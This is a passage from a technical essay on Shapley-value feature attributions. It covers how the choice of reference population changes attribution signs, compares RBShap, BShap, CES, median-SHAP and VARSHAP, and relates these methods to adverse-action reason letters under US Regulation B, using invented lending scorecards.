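The main argument for CES is that it avoids impossible hybrids. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data of a person whose marital status is "never married" and whose relationship is "husband". Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested whether such hybrids matter. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features, in which 1% were outliers because their first five features broke a pattern that held in all the other cases.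 A model detected every outlier, so a good explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to those five features. Explanations that used hybrids failed this test about a quarter of the time when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds of the time at the highest noise level. CES failed far less often. Frye and colleagues knew the true distributions in this test, but with a lender's records CES would have to estimate them.

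Frye and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. With hybrids, the overall attribution for sex in the adjusted network was zero, while CES gave similar explanations for both networks. That zero would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether outcomes still differ by sex. But CES would also credit sex if the model used a legitimate feature that differed between men and women, so a CES attribution to sex does not show that the model uses sex indirectly.

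Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that RBShap and CES suit different purposes. On LendingClub data, they let hypothetical applicants change their most important features to the average value, in the order each explanation suggested. The RBShap order reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This is almost guaranteed for a linear model, since the RBShap value βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is the amount by which the model's output falls when feature i moves to its mean, but it fairly illustrates what RBShap measures. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by CES recovered more of the 40, because CES shared the credit with correlated genes that the model had ignored. Here the biologist wants to learn about the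 genes rather than the model.

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues warn that CES attributions can depend on which features are included in the calculation. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. When they added body mass index to the CES calculation, it received credit and the other features' importance fell, even though the model had not changed. With RBShap, adding an unused column has no effect on the other attributions.

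The argument for RBShap seems stronger when a rejected applicant asks about the lender's decision, provided somebody checks the hybrids for impossible cases. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination can use CES or another test of how predictions vary with sex.

The name SHAP covers more than one method. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced it in 2017, defined the payoff by a conditional average and then approximated it by assuming that the features were independent, which gives RBShap. Janzing and colleagues thought the approximation was right and the definition wrong. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, took the opposite view and developed better estimates of the conditional average because, they argued, assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for linear models. They measured accuracy by closeness to the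 conditional values, so their results cannot settle which definition to use. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for models built from decision trees, use the RBShap rule by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The conditional version remains harder to compute because it requires estimating the distribution of the missing features for every possible coalition.

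### What the axioms settle

All four rows of the mover table satisfy Shapley's original conditions for their own payoffs. The trouble is that a condition such as "a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing" applies to the payoff rule, and under CES an unused feature does change the payoff. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state the conditions for the model itself:

- **Dummy.** A feature that the model ignores gets zero.
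- **Linearity.** Attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- **Symmetry.** If the model treats two features interchangeably, and both have the same value in the explained input and the same value in the reference, they get equal attributions.
- **Affine scale invariance.** Switching a feature from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change its attribution.
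- **Demand monotonicity.** If the model's output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature in the explained input never lowers its attribution.

They conclude that BShap is the only method that meets all of these, under some technical conditions. The proof turns each explanation into two cost-sharing problems, in which people split the cost of a service according to how much they use, and applies an existing theorem from economics. That theorem also requires the sum rule, which their final statement for models leaves out. The rule is necessary because a method that reported half of every BShap value would pass the other five tests.

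Shapley's own four conditions don't single out BShap, because infinitely many methods satisfy them when features are continuous. One is Integrated Gradients, which moves all features together from the reference to the explained input in small steps and adds up each feature's effect over the steps. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³, a reference of (0, 0) and an explained input of (5, 1), Integrated Gradients splits the total of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while BShap splits it into 170 and 46. Requiring demand monotonicity selects BShap, and requiring proportional shares in cases like this one selects Integrated Gradients. The uniqueness result is therefore not an argument for BShap to someone who prefers proportional shares.

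The result also takes the reference as given. Each reference produces its own BShap explanation, and all of these explanations satisfy the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a reference that matches her on features she cannot change, such as age, so that only changeable features receive credit. They also admit that this flexibility burdens the user, who must choose the reference and interpret its effect, and they suggest RBShap where no single reference is the obvious choice.

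RBShap keeps the dummy, linearity and monotonicity conditions, because averaging preserves them. It keeps symmetry only if the population is symmetric in the two features. This explains why, in the mover table, RBShap gives gender 0.05 and lifting 0.45, even though the model that recommends men who lift well treats the two features alike and the applicant has both. Merrick and Taly call this an artefact of the input distribution. Janzing and colleagues defend a similar case, arguing that a value further from its average should get more credit for the departure from the average prediction. Their defence is convincing if the question is how this applicant differs from the others. Half of the applicants lift poorly and only a tenth are women, so lifting distinguishes him from far more people.

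### Changing the average to a median

In survival analysis, which predicts how long a patient will live or remain free of some event, a few very long survival times can pull the mean well above what most patients experience. Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for survival analysis*, propose median-SHAP, which keeps the Shapley weights but takes the median of the predictions for each coalition instead of the mean. By the sum rule, the attributions then add up to the patient's prediction minus the median prediction. Ter-Minassian and colleagues use "anchor point" for the case a patient is compared with, and argue that a real patient with the median prediction is a better anchor than an imaginary patient with the mean prediction.

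They tested median-SHAP on records of 500 heart attack patients, of whom 215 died. They trained one model to predict survival time and a second to predict whether the first would place a patient above or below the median. If median-SHAP explains how a patient compares with the median, its attributions for the first model should resemble ordinary SHAP attributions for the second. The two did resemble each other for age, heart rate and body mass index. The average gap for age fell from 7.84 to 1.87 on their scale. For congestive heart failure, the gap grew from 0.54 to 1.03 in absolute size. In a breast cancer dataset of 198 patients, three of the four features were also closer and one was further away. These two small datasets give median-SHAP modest support.

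Median-SHAP also lacks the averaging property. Its attributions are not a mean of one-to-one explanations, because the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences. Their total matches that of a comparison between the patient and one median patient, but the attributions themselves are not such a comparison, because the median for each coalition can come from a different case.

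A median reference can hide an effect that a mean would show. In the mover example, 90% of applicants are men, so the median score under the model that recommends every man is 1, and Median-SHAP gives gender zero. That is correct relative to the median applicant, but the explanation leaves out the model's only rule.

### Choosing and reading a variant

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Shapley variants in 3,735 case reviews. The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases were risky, using the same screen layout throughout. No variant reliably improved accuracy over showing no explanation, although much of the argument over these methods assumes that the right one helps people make better decisions. Some variants raised confidence, and the odds of reporting greater confidence were 1.58 times as high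 with conditional explanations and 1.49 times as high with a mean-vector reference. Participants found the product-of-marginals explanations clearest, even though that method uses artificial reference cases. These results give a lender no reason to expect that switching variants will make reviewers more accurate, and some reason to worry that it could make them overconfident.

The variants still answer different questions, and a reader can misinterpret even a zero attribution. *Null importance* (2026) points out that what a zero means depends entirely on the payoff rule. Under RBShap or a single reference, a feature that the model uses can get zero, as income can in a linear model when the applicant's income is exactly average. Under CES, even a feature that the model ignores can get a nonzero attribution.

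| Variant | What the analyst supplies | Question answered | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BShap with a real case | One reference case | Why this prediction rather than that person's? | The same reasons separate the applicant from everyone with that person's outcome |
| BShap with the mean vector | The average of each feature | Why this prediction rather than the one for a composite with average values? | The applicant was compared with the average prediction, or with a typical person |
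| RBShap | A group of reference cases | Averaged over the group, how does each value move the prediction away from a member's? | Every member of the group differs from the applicant in this way |
| RBShap with an artificial population | The distribution or range of each feature | How does each value move the prediction away from those of constructed cases? | The references are real people |
| CES | A population, and a way to average over matching cases | How much does learning each value change the expected prediction? | The model uses every feature that gets credit |
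| Median-SHAP | A population, usually with a way to draw matching cases | How does each value shift the median prediction? | The attributions come from swapping values with one median person |

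## Why signs reverse when the reference changes

People reading an attribution usually look at the sign first, to see whether a feature counted for or against them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes the sign as the direction of a feature's influence. That direction depends on the reference population. The same income can count in an applicant's favour under one reference population and against them under another, even though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. This is easiest to see in a model that scores each feature separately.

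### Additive models

Many lenders use scorecards that give points for each feature and add them up. Such a model is additive:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

where c is a constant and gᵢ is the rule that turns feature i into points. Against a single reference r, switching feature i from the reference's value to the applicant's changes the score by gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(rᵢ). The change is the same whichever features have already switched, because their points cancel. Averaging over the orders of entry therefore makes no difference, and averaging over a reference population gives the RBShap attribution:

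φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(rᵢ)]

A feature's attribution is the applicant's points for that feature minus the population's average points for it. The attribution is positive if the applicant's points are above the average and negative if they are below it. A different population may have an average on the other side of the applicant's points, which reverses the sign.

The formula uses the average number of points, which can differ from the points an average person would get. Suppose a lender gives one point for each year since an applicant opened their oldest account, up to a maximum of ten. Half of the reference population have had an account for 2 years and half for 30, so they average 16 years but only 6 points. An applicant whose oldest account is 8 years old has 8 points and so gets +2, even though the account is much newer than average.

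In a linear model, the attribution is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), so its sign depends only on which side of the feature's mean the person is on. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, asked whether this still holds when a lender converts a linear score into a probability. They studied logit and probit models, which use an S-shaped curve for this, and assumed two independent, normally distributed features. A person who is average on both features gets zero for each when the output is the linear score, but a positive attribution for both when the output is the probability and the average linear score is above zero. With an average score of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, their probit formulas give +0.14 and +0.05.

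The sign can reverse because the curve that converts scores to probabilities flattens towards the top, so people with high scores gain less probability than people with low scores lose. The average probability in the population is 0.66, while a person with average features has a probability of 0.84. Someone slightly below average on a feature can therefore get a negative attribution for the score and a positive one for the probability, even with the same reference population.

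### Models that always rise with a feature

A model does not have to be additive for the sign to be predictable. It may be enough that the model is monotone in the feature, meaning that raising the feature never lowers the output when everything else stays the same. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) gives the example of a default model in which an extra missed payment should never reduce the estimated risk.

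For such a model, the sign of a BShap attribution follows xᵢ − rᵢ. BShap computes φᵢ as a sum, with positive weights, of differences f(z(x, r, S ∪ {i})) − f(z(x, r, S)). The two hybrids in each difference are identical except for feature i, which has the applicant's value xᵢ in the first and the reference's value rᵢ in the second. If xᵢ is at least as high as rᵢ, none of the differences can be negative, so φᵢ cannot be negative. By the same argument, φᵢ cannot be positive if xᵢ is lower than rᵢ, and it is zero if the two are equal. If the model strictly rises with the feature, φᵢ has exactly the sign of xᵢ − rᵢ. For a model that falls as the feature rises, the signs are reversed.

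Chen gets the same result from demand monotonicity, one of the conditions that BShap meets. A feature's attribution is zero when the applicant's value matches the reference, and raising the value from there can't lower the attribution. *Explaining Risks* (2025) states the result for payoffs in general, including averages over a population. If adding a feature never lowers any coalition's payoff, the feature's attribution is not negative.

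The result doesn't require a feature's values to have a natural order. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) applies it to words, using FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text. The paper compares a sentence reporting strong quarterly earnings, which scored 0.94, with a neutral sentence about an annual financial statement, which scored −0.04. The word "strong" got +0.95 of the 0.98 difference. The paper's theorem requires only that the model never rates a text lower with "strong" than with the reference's wording, whatever the rest of the text. "Strong" would probably get a negative attribution against a sentence that reported exceptional earnings.

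The proof also shows that raising the reference's value rᵢ can only lower φᵢ or leave it unchanged, because rᵢ appears only in the second hybrid of each bracket. For example, replacing the reference with a richer but otherwise identical person never increases the attribution to an applicant's income. This guarantee doesn't apply when references differ in several features at once, as real reference groups usually do.

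When the reference is a group of people, monotonicity settles the sign only if the applicant is at or beyond one end of the group's range. One example is Pliatsika's case study of a 28-year-old woman who works full time for the US federal government, has an associate's degree (a two-year college qualification) and earns less than $50,000. Pliatsika explained a model's prediction of her income first against the whole population, and then against full-time federal employees with an associate's degree or more. Schooling was much more important in the second explanation. Nobody in that group has less schooling than she does, so if more schooling raises the model's prediction, hers can't count in her favour. The whole population includes people with less schooling, and comparisons with them partly cancel the unfavourable ones.

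### When features interact

If the effect of one feature depends on another, a sign can reverse even though the reference's value for the feature itself stays the same. Take a model that multiplies two features, f = a × b. Against one reference, a can switch before b or after it. Switching first changes the output by (aₓ − aᵣ) × bᵣ, and switching second changes it by (aₓ − aᵣ) × bₓ. The attribution is the average of the two:

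φₐ = ½ (aₓ − aᵣ)(bₓ + bᵣ)

If b is never negative, the model is monotone in a and the sign follows aₓ − aᵣ, as before. If b can be negative, the sign also depends on bₓ + bᵣ, and therefore on the reference's value for b.

Suppose a lender scores small businesses by multiplying their borrowing by their sales growth, on the theory that debt is good for a growing firm and bad for a shrinking one. A firm with borrowing of 3 and growth of 2 scores 6. The first reference has borrowing of 1 and growth of 1, and the second has borrowing of 1 and growth of −4.

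| Reference | Its score | Borrowing | Growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing 1, growth 1 | 1 | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| Borrowing 1, growth −4 | −4 | −2 | +12 | +10 |

When the reference is the shrinking firm, the applicant's borrowing has a Shapley value of −2, which is the average of two effects. Raising borrowing from 1 to 3 while growth is still −4 lowers the score by 8 points, and raising it at the applicant's own growth rate adds 4. The value is negative even though borrowing helps the applicant's score at its actual growth rate.

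With a reference population, a reversal doesn't even require negative values. Averaging the formula over a population gives

φₐ = ½ [ (aₓ − ā)(bₓ + b̄) − Cov(a, b) ]

where ā and b̄ are the population's means and Cov(a, b) is the covariance, which is positive when people with a high a also tend to have a high b. Suppose the applicant's a is 2, and there are two reference people, with a = 1, b = 1 and a = 3, b = 3. The covariance is 1, so the attribution of a is −0.5. Now let the same two people exchange their values of b, so that the pairs are (1, 3) and (3, 1). Each column still contains a 1 and a 3, but the covariance is −1 and the attribution is +0.5. An analyst who compared the two populations one feature at a time would find no difference between them. A population constructed by drawing each feature separately from its column would have a covariance of zero, and the attribution would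 be zero too.

### One loan under four references

A linear score is enough to produce several reversals at once. An invented lender uses

f = 2 × income − 3 × utilisation + 5 × account years

with income in thousands of dollars, utilisation as the percentage of available credit in use, and account years as the average age of the applicant's accounts. It approves anyone who scores 60 or more. The applicant has an income of 60, a utilisation of 50 and 6 account years, so his score is 120 − 150 + 30 = 0 and the lender rejects him.

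When the reference is all applicants, who average 50 for income, 55 for utilisation and 7 for account years, his income contributes 2 × (60 − 50) = +20, his utilisation contributes −3 × (50 − 55) = +15, and his account years contribute 5 × (6 − 7) = −5. The other rows of the table are calculated in the same way.

| Reference population | Mean income, utilisation, account years | Mean score | Income | Utilisation | Account years | Total |
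|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50, 55, 7 | −30 | +20 | +15 | −5 | +30 |
| Approved | 75, 30, 10 | 110 | −30 | −60 | −20 | −110 |
| Denied | 25, 80, 4 | −170 | +70 | +90 | +10 | +170 |
| Barely approved | 74, 42, 7.6 | 60 | −28 | −24 | −8 | −60 |

The mean score of the barely approved applicants is the cutoff itself, so in this example they all scored exactly 60.

Compared with all applicants, his income and utilisation count in his favour, and only his account years count against him. Compared with either all the approved applicants or just the barely approved, all three count against him, and account years matter least. Utilisation matters most in the first of these comparisons, and income in the second. Compared with the denied applicants, nothing counts against him. Where the law requires a lender to list its main reasons for refusing credit, the reasons in its letter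 would depend on which reference it used.

He needs 60 more points. If he changed only one thing, he could get them by raising his income from $60,000 to $90,000, cutting his utilisation from 50% to 30%, or waiting 12 years. A letter based on the first row would mention only the 12-year wait.

The first row is also the average of the second and third, because half of the applicants are approved and half are denied. For income, the average of −30 and +70 is +20. The general rule applies to any model. If a reference population consists of groups with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then

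φᵢ(whole population) = p₁ φᵢ(group 1) + p₂ φᵢ(group 2) + …

This holds because an RBShap attribution is an average of one-to-one comparisons, and an average over everyone is the weighted average of the group averages. CES doesn't have this property.

The sign of a feature's Shapley value can therefore depend on the share of applicants who are approved, even if the lender's formula, its cutoff, and the averages within the approved and denied groups stay the same.

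| Share approved | Income | Utilisation | Account years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +50 | +60 | +4 |
| 50% | +20 | +15 | −5 |
| 65% | +5 | −7.5 | −9.5 |
| 80% | −10 | −30 | −14 |

The Shapley value for account years turns negative once more than a third of applicants are approved. The value for utilisation turns negative at 60% and the value for income at 70%. A marketing campaign that attracts people with good credit could therefore reverse this applicant's explanation, though he would still score 0 and be 60 points short.

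### The total difference between two references

Pliatsika gives a lemma for the difference between two explanations of the same prediction. The sum rule fixes each explanation's total at f(x) minus the mean prediction of its reference population. When we subtract one total from the other, f(x) cancels:

total against D₁ − total against D₂ = mean prediction in D₂ − mean prediction in D₁

In the loan example, the attributions total +30 against all applicants and −110 against approved applicants. The difference of 140 equals the difference between the two groups' mean scores, −30 for all applicants and 110 for approved ones, so an analyst can work it out before calculating any attributions.

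The lemma covers only totals. Suppose the lender has another group of applicants at the cutoff, whose averages are 45 for income, 20 for utilisation and 6 for account years. Their mean score is 60, the same as that of the barely approved applicants in the table, so the applicant's total is −60 against either group. Against the new group, his income contributes +30, his utilisation −90 and his account years 0. Income was the leading reason against him when he was compared with the barely approved applicants, but now it counts in his favour.

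For the same reason, the lemma doesn't quite support Pliatsika's claim that comparing a student with an F group and then with an A+ group would invert the signs of the contributions. For a student with a grade in between, the total must change from positive to negative, but the contributions of individual features need not change sign. All three signs reverse between the denied and approved rows of the loan table because this applicant is between the two groups on every feature. If he had 12 account years instead of 6, that feature would contribute +40 against the denied group and +10 against the approved group.

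### Whether the dependence is a defect

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should depend on the reference. The argument that this dependence is a defect is strongest for CES, which can credit features that the model ignores. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that the sign of this credit can reverse when only the data changes. If a model uses only one of its two features, the unused feature gets half the difference between the average prediction for people who have the same value of that feature as the person being explained and the average for everyone.

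Suppose a lender's score depends only on income and averages 70 in both a town and a city. If renters average 60 in the town and 80 in the city, a tenant gets −5 for renting in the town and +5 in the city. RBShap gives renting zero in both places, so this objection doesn't apply to it. Under RBShap, a sign can reverse only for a feature that the model uses somewhere.

In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) also object to RBShap. They argue that a local explanation should reflect how the model behaves near the explained case, and that distant data should not alter it. To show the problem, they simulated 1,000 patients in group A, 5,000 in group B and 5,000 in group C, each with two measurements, X₁ and X₂. In the first dataset, the outcome for every patient was X₁ + 0.2X₂. In the second, only group C's outcome changed, to X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂.

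They explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where both measurements are 0. With the first dataset, SHAP gave both features positive attributions. With the second, X₁'s attribution rose and X₂'s became negative, although the model behaved the same way near this patient. Their own method and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the explained case, gave more consistent results.

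The experiment changed the model as well as the data. The researchers trained a new neural network on each dataset, and when they repeated the test with the formulas themselves as models, the formula for group C was different too. The second model therefore made new predictions for group C, nearly half of the patients, so a comparison with the average patient ought to change. The experiment shows that SHAP attributions respond to the model's behaviour far from the explained case, but it doesn't show what happens when only the reference changes. Gajewski and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Bilodeau and others that SHAP can give arbitrarily different attributions for two models that behave identically near a case. That result, too, concerns a change in the model.

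In the loan example, the formula never changes and each feature has the same effect everywhere, so the signs reverse only because the reference changes. The dependence that Gajewski and colleagues describe is therefore real. The important question is whether their alternative would serve the applicant better.

VARSHAP keeps Shapley's weights but uses a different payoff. It adds random noise to the explained person's features and measures how much the variance of the predictions falls when a feature stays at its true value. For a linear model, the attribution of feature i is −βᵢ² times the variance of its noise. If the noise in the loan example has standard deviations of 20 for income, 25 for utilisation and 4 for account years, the attributions are −1,600, −5,625 and −400. Every applicant, approved or rejected, gets these same three numbers. They show that the score is most sensitive to utilisation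 for changes of these sizes, but not whether utilisation counted for or against this applicant.

VARSHAP also depends on distant data more than its purpose suggests. Gajewski and colleagues centre the noise on the person whose prediction is being explained, but set its size from each feature's variance in the training data. If some very rich applicants were added to that data, the variance of income would rise, and so would the importance VARSHAP gives to income for everyone else.

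The VARSHAP paper compares the method with several versions of LIME and of KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, on data about handwritten digits, wine quality and Parkinson's disease. The best VARSHAP settings had an average rank of 3.39, where lower is better, against 3.74 for KernelSHAP with references sampled from the data. Most of that advantage came from measures of stability and simplicity. KernelSHAP came first on three of the six measures of faithfulness to the model, and LIME came first on the other three.

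Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues raised a similar concern earlier, in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021), but drew a milder conclusion. They still compare the explained case with others, but give more weight to references near it. Their example is a case whose prediction is higher than the population's average but lower than its neighbours' average. If a model with a single feature predicts 5 for that case, and its predictions average 3 across the population and 8 among the neighbours, the feature gets +2 against the population and −3 against the neighbours.

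Both numbers are correct, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues present their method as a complement to ordinary SHAP. They use the linearity of Shapley values to split the ordinary attribution into a part from the neighbourhood and a remainder, much as the loan example splits into approved and denied applicants. They also suggest plotting the attributions as the neighbourhood widens, to show where a sign changes.

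Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, make a stronger objection, which applies even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Their model uses one pair of features for some people and a different pair for others, depending on the value of another feature. A person can then get a nonzero attribution for a feature that the model does not use in her prediction.

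A lender might score existing customers on their account history and new customers on their income, at 2 points per $1,000. The applicant is an existing customer, so her income does not affect her score. She earns $10,000 less than average, and 60% of the reference population are new customers, with income unrelated to customer type. The Shapley calculation changes features from a reference person's values to hers, one at a time, and averages over all orders. Changing income affects the score only when the reference person is a new customer and income changes before customer type, which happens in half of the orders. Income's attribution is therefore ½ × 0.6 × 2 × (−10) = −6.

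The −6 arises because the hybrids include versions of her that the lender scores as a new customer, so it would be wrong to read it as a reason for her rejection. Using only existing customers as references would remove this particular error, since all of the hybrids would then use the scoring rule for existing customers and her income would get exactly zero. Amoukou and Brunel instead propose grouping people by which features matter for their predictions and measuring how much accuracy falls within a group when a model can't use a feature. Like VARSHAP, this measures importance and doesn't indicate whether a feature counted for or against someone.

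Sarpong and Commey, by contrast, call dependence on the reference "the correct behaviour", because attributions computed with different references answer different questions. They count it as a failure only if researchers leave the reference unstated or claim that their attribution is the canonical one. They apply this view even to an earlier finding that the signs of most features' Integrated Gradients attributions can change when the reference changes from all zeros to the mean.

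*RelShap* (2026) takes a third position, that the choice of reference data hardly matters as long as its distribution matches that of the training data. This is reasonable for the choice the paper discusses, between a model's training data and the full dataset, because both contain roughly the same mix of people. It doesn't apply to a choice between all applicants and approved applicants, because those groups differ by design.

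Sarpong and Commey's position seems right when someone asks a contrastive question. A rejected applicant may want to know what separates him from the people the lender approved, and the answer should depend on who those people are. The critics are right if he instead wants to know how his score would respond to small changes in his own circumstances, because comparing him with thousands of strangers is a poor way to find that out.

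Stating the reference is also a weaker safeguard than it may appear. The lender in the example could accurately write to the applicant that, compared with all applicants, his income and utilisation counted in his favour and only his account years counted against him. The lender would meet both of Sarpong and Commey's conditions, since it would have stated its reference and claimed nothing canonical, but the applicant would still not know that his utilisation was 20 points above that of the average approved applicant.

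## Average, approved and barely approved applicants as references

US law would let a lender send that letter. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give its principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, also publishes an official commentary on it. The part on denial notices, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two methods that a lender with a scoring system can use to choose its reasons:

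- Take the applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score, and work out their average score on each factor. The reasons are the factors on which the rejected applicant fell furthest below those averages.
- Do the same with the averages of all applicants.

Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either method. The CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The comment also doesn't require the lender to disclose which group it used.

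The two methods would give the applicant in the earlier loan example different leading reasons, and either letter would follow the comment.

### Shortfalls and attributions

Both methods assume a scorecard that gives points for each factor and adds them up. If gᵢ(xᵢ) is the applicant's points for factor i, and E[gᵢ(rᵢ)] is the average points of the comparison group, then

shortfallᵢ = E[gᵢ(rᵢ)] − gᵢ(xᵢ)

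For an additive model, the RBShap attribution subtracts the same two terms in the opposite order, so shortfallᵢ = −φᵢ. The factor with the largest shortfall therefore has the most negative attribution. A lender that applies either method to a scorecard is already ranking factors by their Shapley values, with barely approved applicants or all applicants as the reference population. If the model predicts the risk of default, a high score is bad, so the signs reverse and the main reasons are the factors with the largest positive attributions.

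An invented scorecard shows how much the choice of group matters. It gives up to 100 points for payment history, 60 for utilisation and 120 for account age, and the lender approves anyone with at least 180. A rejected applicant scores 60, 30 and 50, a total of 140. Each cell of the table gives the reference's points, with the applicant's shortfall in brackets.

| Reference | Payment history | Utilisation | Account age | Total |
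|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 65 (5) | 45 (15) | 52 (2) | 162 (22) |
| Average of barely approved applicants | 85 (25) | 40 (10) | 57 (7) | 182 (42) |
| Average of all approved applicants | 92 (32) | 52 (22) | 70 (20) | 214 (74) |
| Maximum points | 100 (40) | 60 (30) | 120 (70) | 280 (140) |

The leading reason is utilisation when the reference is all applicants, payment history when it is either approved group, and account age when it is the maximum score. Full marks for payment history would have been just enough for approval, but full marks for utilisation would have left this applicant at 170, which is too low. A letter could list all three factors here, but on a scorecard with a dozen factors, the ranking would determine which four the letter lists.

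The sum rule is a good reason to use the barely approved group as the reference. Under this rule, the shortfalls add up to the group's average score minus the applicant's score. Everyone in the barely approved group has passed and the applicant has not, so the total is always positive and at least one factor must show a shortfall. A comparison with the average of all applicants may show none. Suppose another applicant has 70, 48 and 55 points on the same scorecard. The total of 173 is too low for approval, but the applicant is above the all-applicant average on every factor, so the lender would have no shortfall to report. Compared with the barely approved group, the same applicant is 15 points short on payment history.

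This problem can arise only when the average applicant would fail. If a lender approves most applicants, the average score across all of them is usually a passing one, and comparing a rejected applicant with that average makes more sense.

The all-applicant average comes from the largest group and stays the same when the lender moves its cutoff, which gives auditors a fixed reference. But it shifts with the mix of people who apply. The CFPB allows lenders to calculate the averages while developing the system, so a lender could also be comparing today's applicants with those of several years ago.

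### Beyond the scorecard

A neural network or a large set of decision trees has no points for each factor, so a lender has to find a substitute for "the applicant's score on this factor". RBShap is a natural candidate because it reproduces the CFPB's methods exactly on a scorecard. But replacing one value at a time in the applicant's record while keeping the rest fixed would give the same numbers on an additive scorecard, and so would Integrated Gradients. These methods give different results only when features interact, which is when the lender needs a substitute. The match with Regulation B therefore doesn't make Shapley values the legally correct extension. A lender still has to show that its results are "substantially similar", and the CFPB does not define the phrase.

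Some denials can be explained without a reference. For example, a lender that automatically rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy has to give the bankruptcy as the reason, no matter how the applicant compares with others on the remaining factors.

### Points below the maximum

The last row of the scorecard table uses the points below maximum method. For each factor, the lender subtracts the applicant's points from the maximum possible. On an additive scorecard, the result equals the BShap value with its sign reversed, where the reference is an imaginary applicant with the best value for every factor.

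The method is easy to run because it needs no data on other applicants, its reference changes only when the scorecard does, and no shortfall can be negative. A scorecard developer can work out the reasons before any applications arrive.

The ranking depends heavily on the maximum number of points the scorecard allows for each factor. In the example, account age carries up to 120 points, and few people get close to that. The average approved applicant is 8 points below the maximum on payment history, 8 on utilisation and 50 on account age. Account age would therefore be the leading "reason" for a typical approved customer as well as for the rejected one, so it does little to explain the difference between them. The CFPB's comment also doesn't name this method, so a lender would have to argue that its results resemble those of one of the two methods the comment does name, and in this example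 they don't.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe it as common practice for lenders to set the reference at or near the maximum predictor values within their approval region. They consider percentiles, such as the median, arguably more reasonable.

### All applicants or accepted ones

Merrick and Taly compared all applicants with accepted applicants as reference populations for their Lending Club model, an ensemble of decision trees with five features. The model gave the high-income borrower described earlier a score of 0.28 and rejected the application. The score predicts default, so a positive attribution pushes towards rejection.

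| Feature | Against all applications | Against accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average prediction for the references | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The attributions in the right-hand column sum to 0.09 more than those on the left, which is the difference between the two average predictions. Merrick and Taly conclude that someone who saw only the comparison with all applications would wrongly think that credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio were unimportant for the rejection.

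Switching the reference from all applications to accepted ones has a real but fairly modest effect. Recently opened accounts and address are the top two features in both columns, and together they still make up about two-thirds of the total against accepted applications. The change affects the features below them. A letter based on all applications could include two reasons, while one based on accepted applications could include enough to fill four places. The test covers a single borrower, whom Merrick and Taly picked because the rejection seemed counter-intuitive. Both worked for Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation software, so they had an interest in showing that their approach finds things that others miss.

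The same paper shows why the debt-to-income ratio got an attribution of zero when the references were all applications. Merrick and Taly grouped the individual comparisons into five clusters by the similarity of their attributions. Relative to one cluster, with 24% of the references, the ratio raised the borrower's predicted risk by 0.04. Relative to two others, with 29% between them, it lowered the risk by 0.05 and 0.06. The average prediction was 0.10 in the first cluster and 0.18 and 0.22 in those two. The zero therefore arose mostly because comparisons with safer borrowers and comparisons with riskier ones cancelled out. Restricting the references to accepted applications removes most of the riskier borrowers.

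Address is the second reason in the table under either reference, and an applicant might reasonably ask what it has to do with repaying a loan. Under the CFPB's comment, a lender can't leave out a principal reason just because its link to creditworthiness is unclear. A real lender would therefore still face that question with a better choice of reference.

### How far above the cutoff

"Approved" applicants range from people who barely passed to customers with almost no risk of default. A very low-risk reference can dominate the explanation, as the worked example in Nair and colleagues' paper shows.

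All six worked in the model risk group at Wells Fargo, which has to send denial letters and would benefit from a simple, defensible way to write them. They simulated 50,000 credit card customers with ten features and trained a neural network to predict default. They constrained the network so that the predicted risk could move in only one direction as each of six features, such as the number of late accounts, increased. They declined anyone with a predicted risk above 25%. They then explained two declined applicants with BShap, using the log odds of default as the output and a single reference set to the 75th percentile of each feature, which had a predicted risk of 1.6%.

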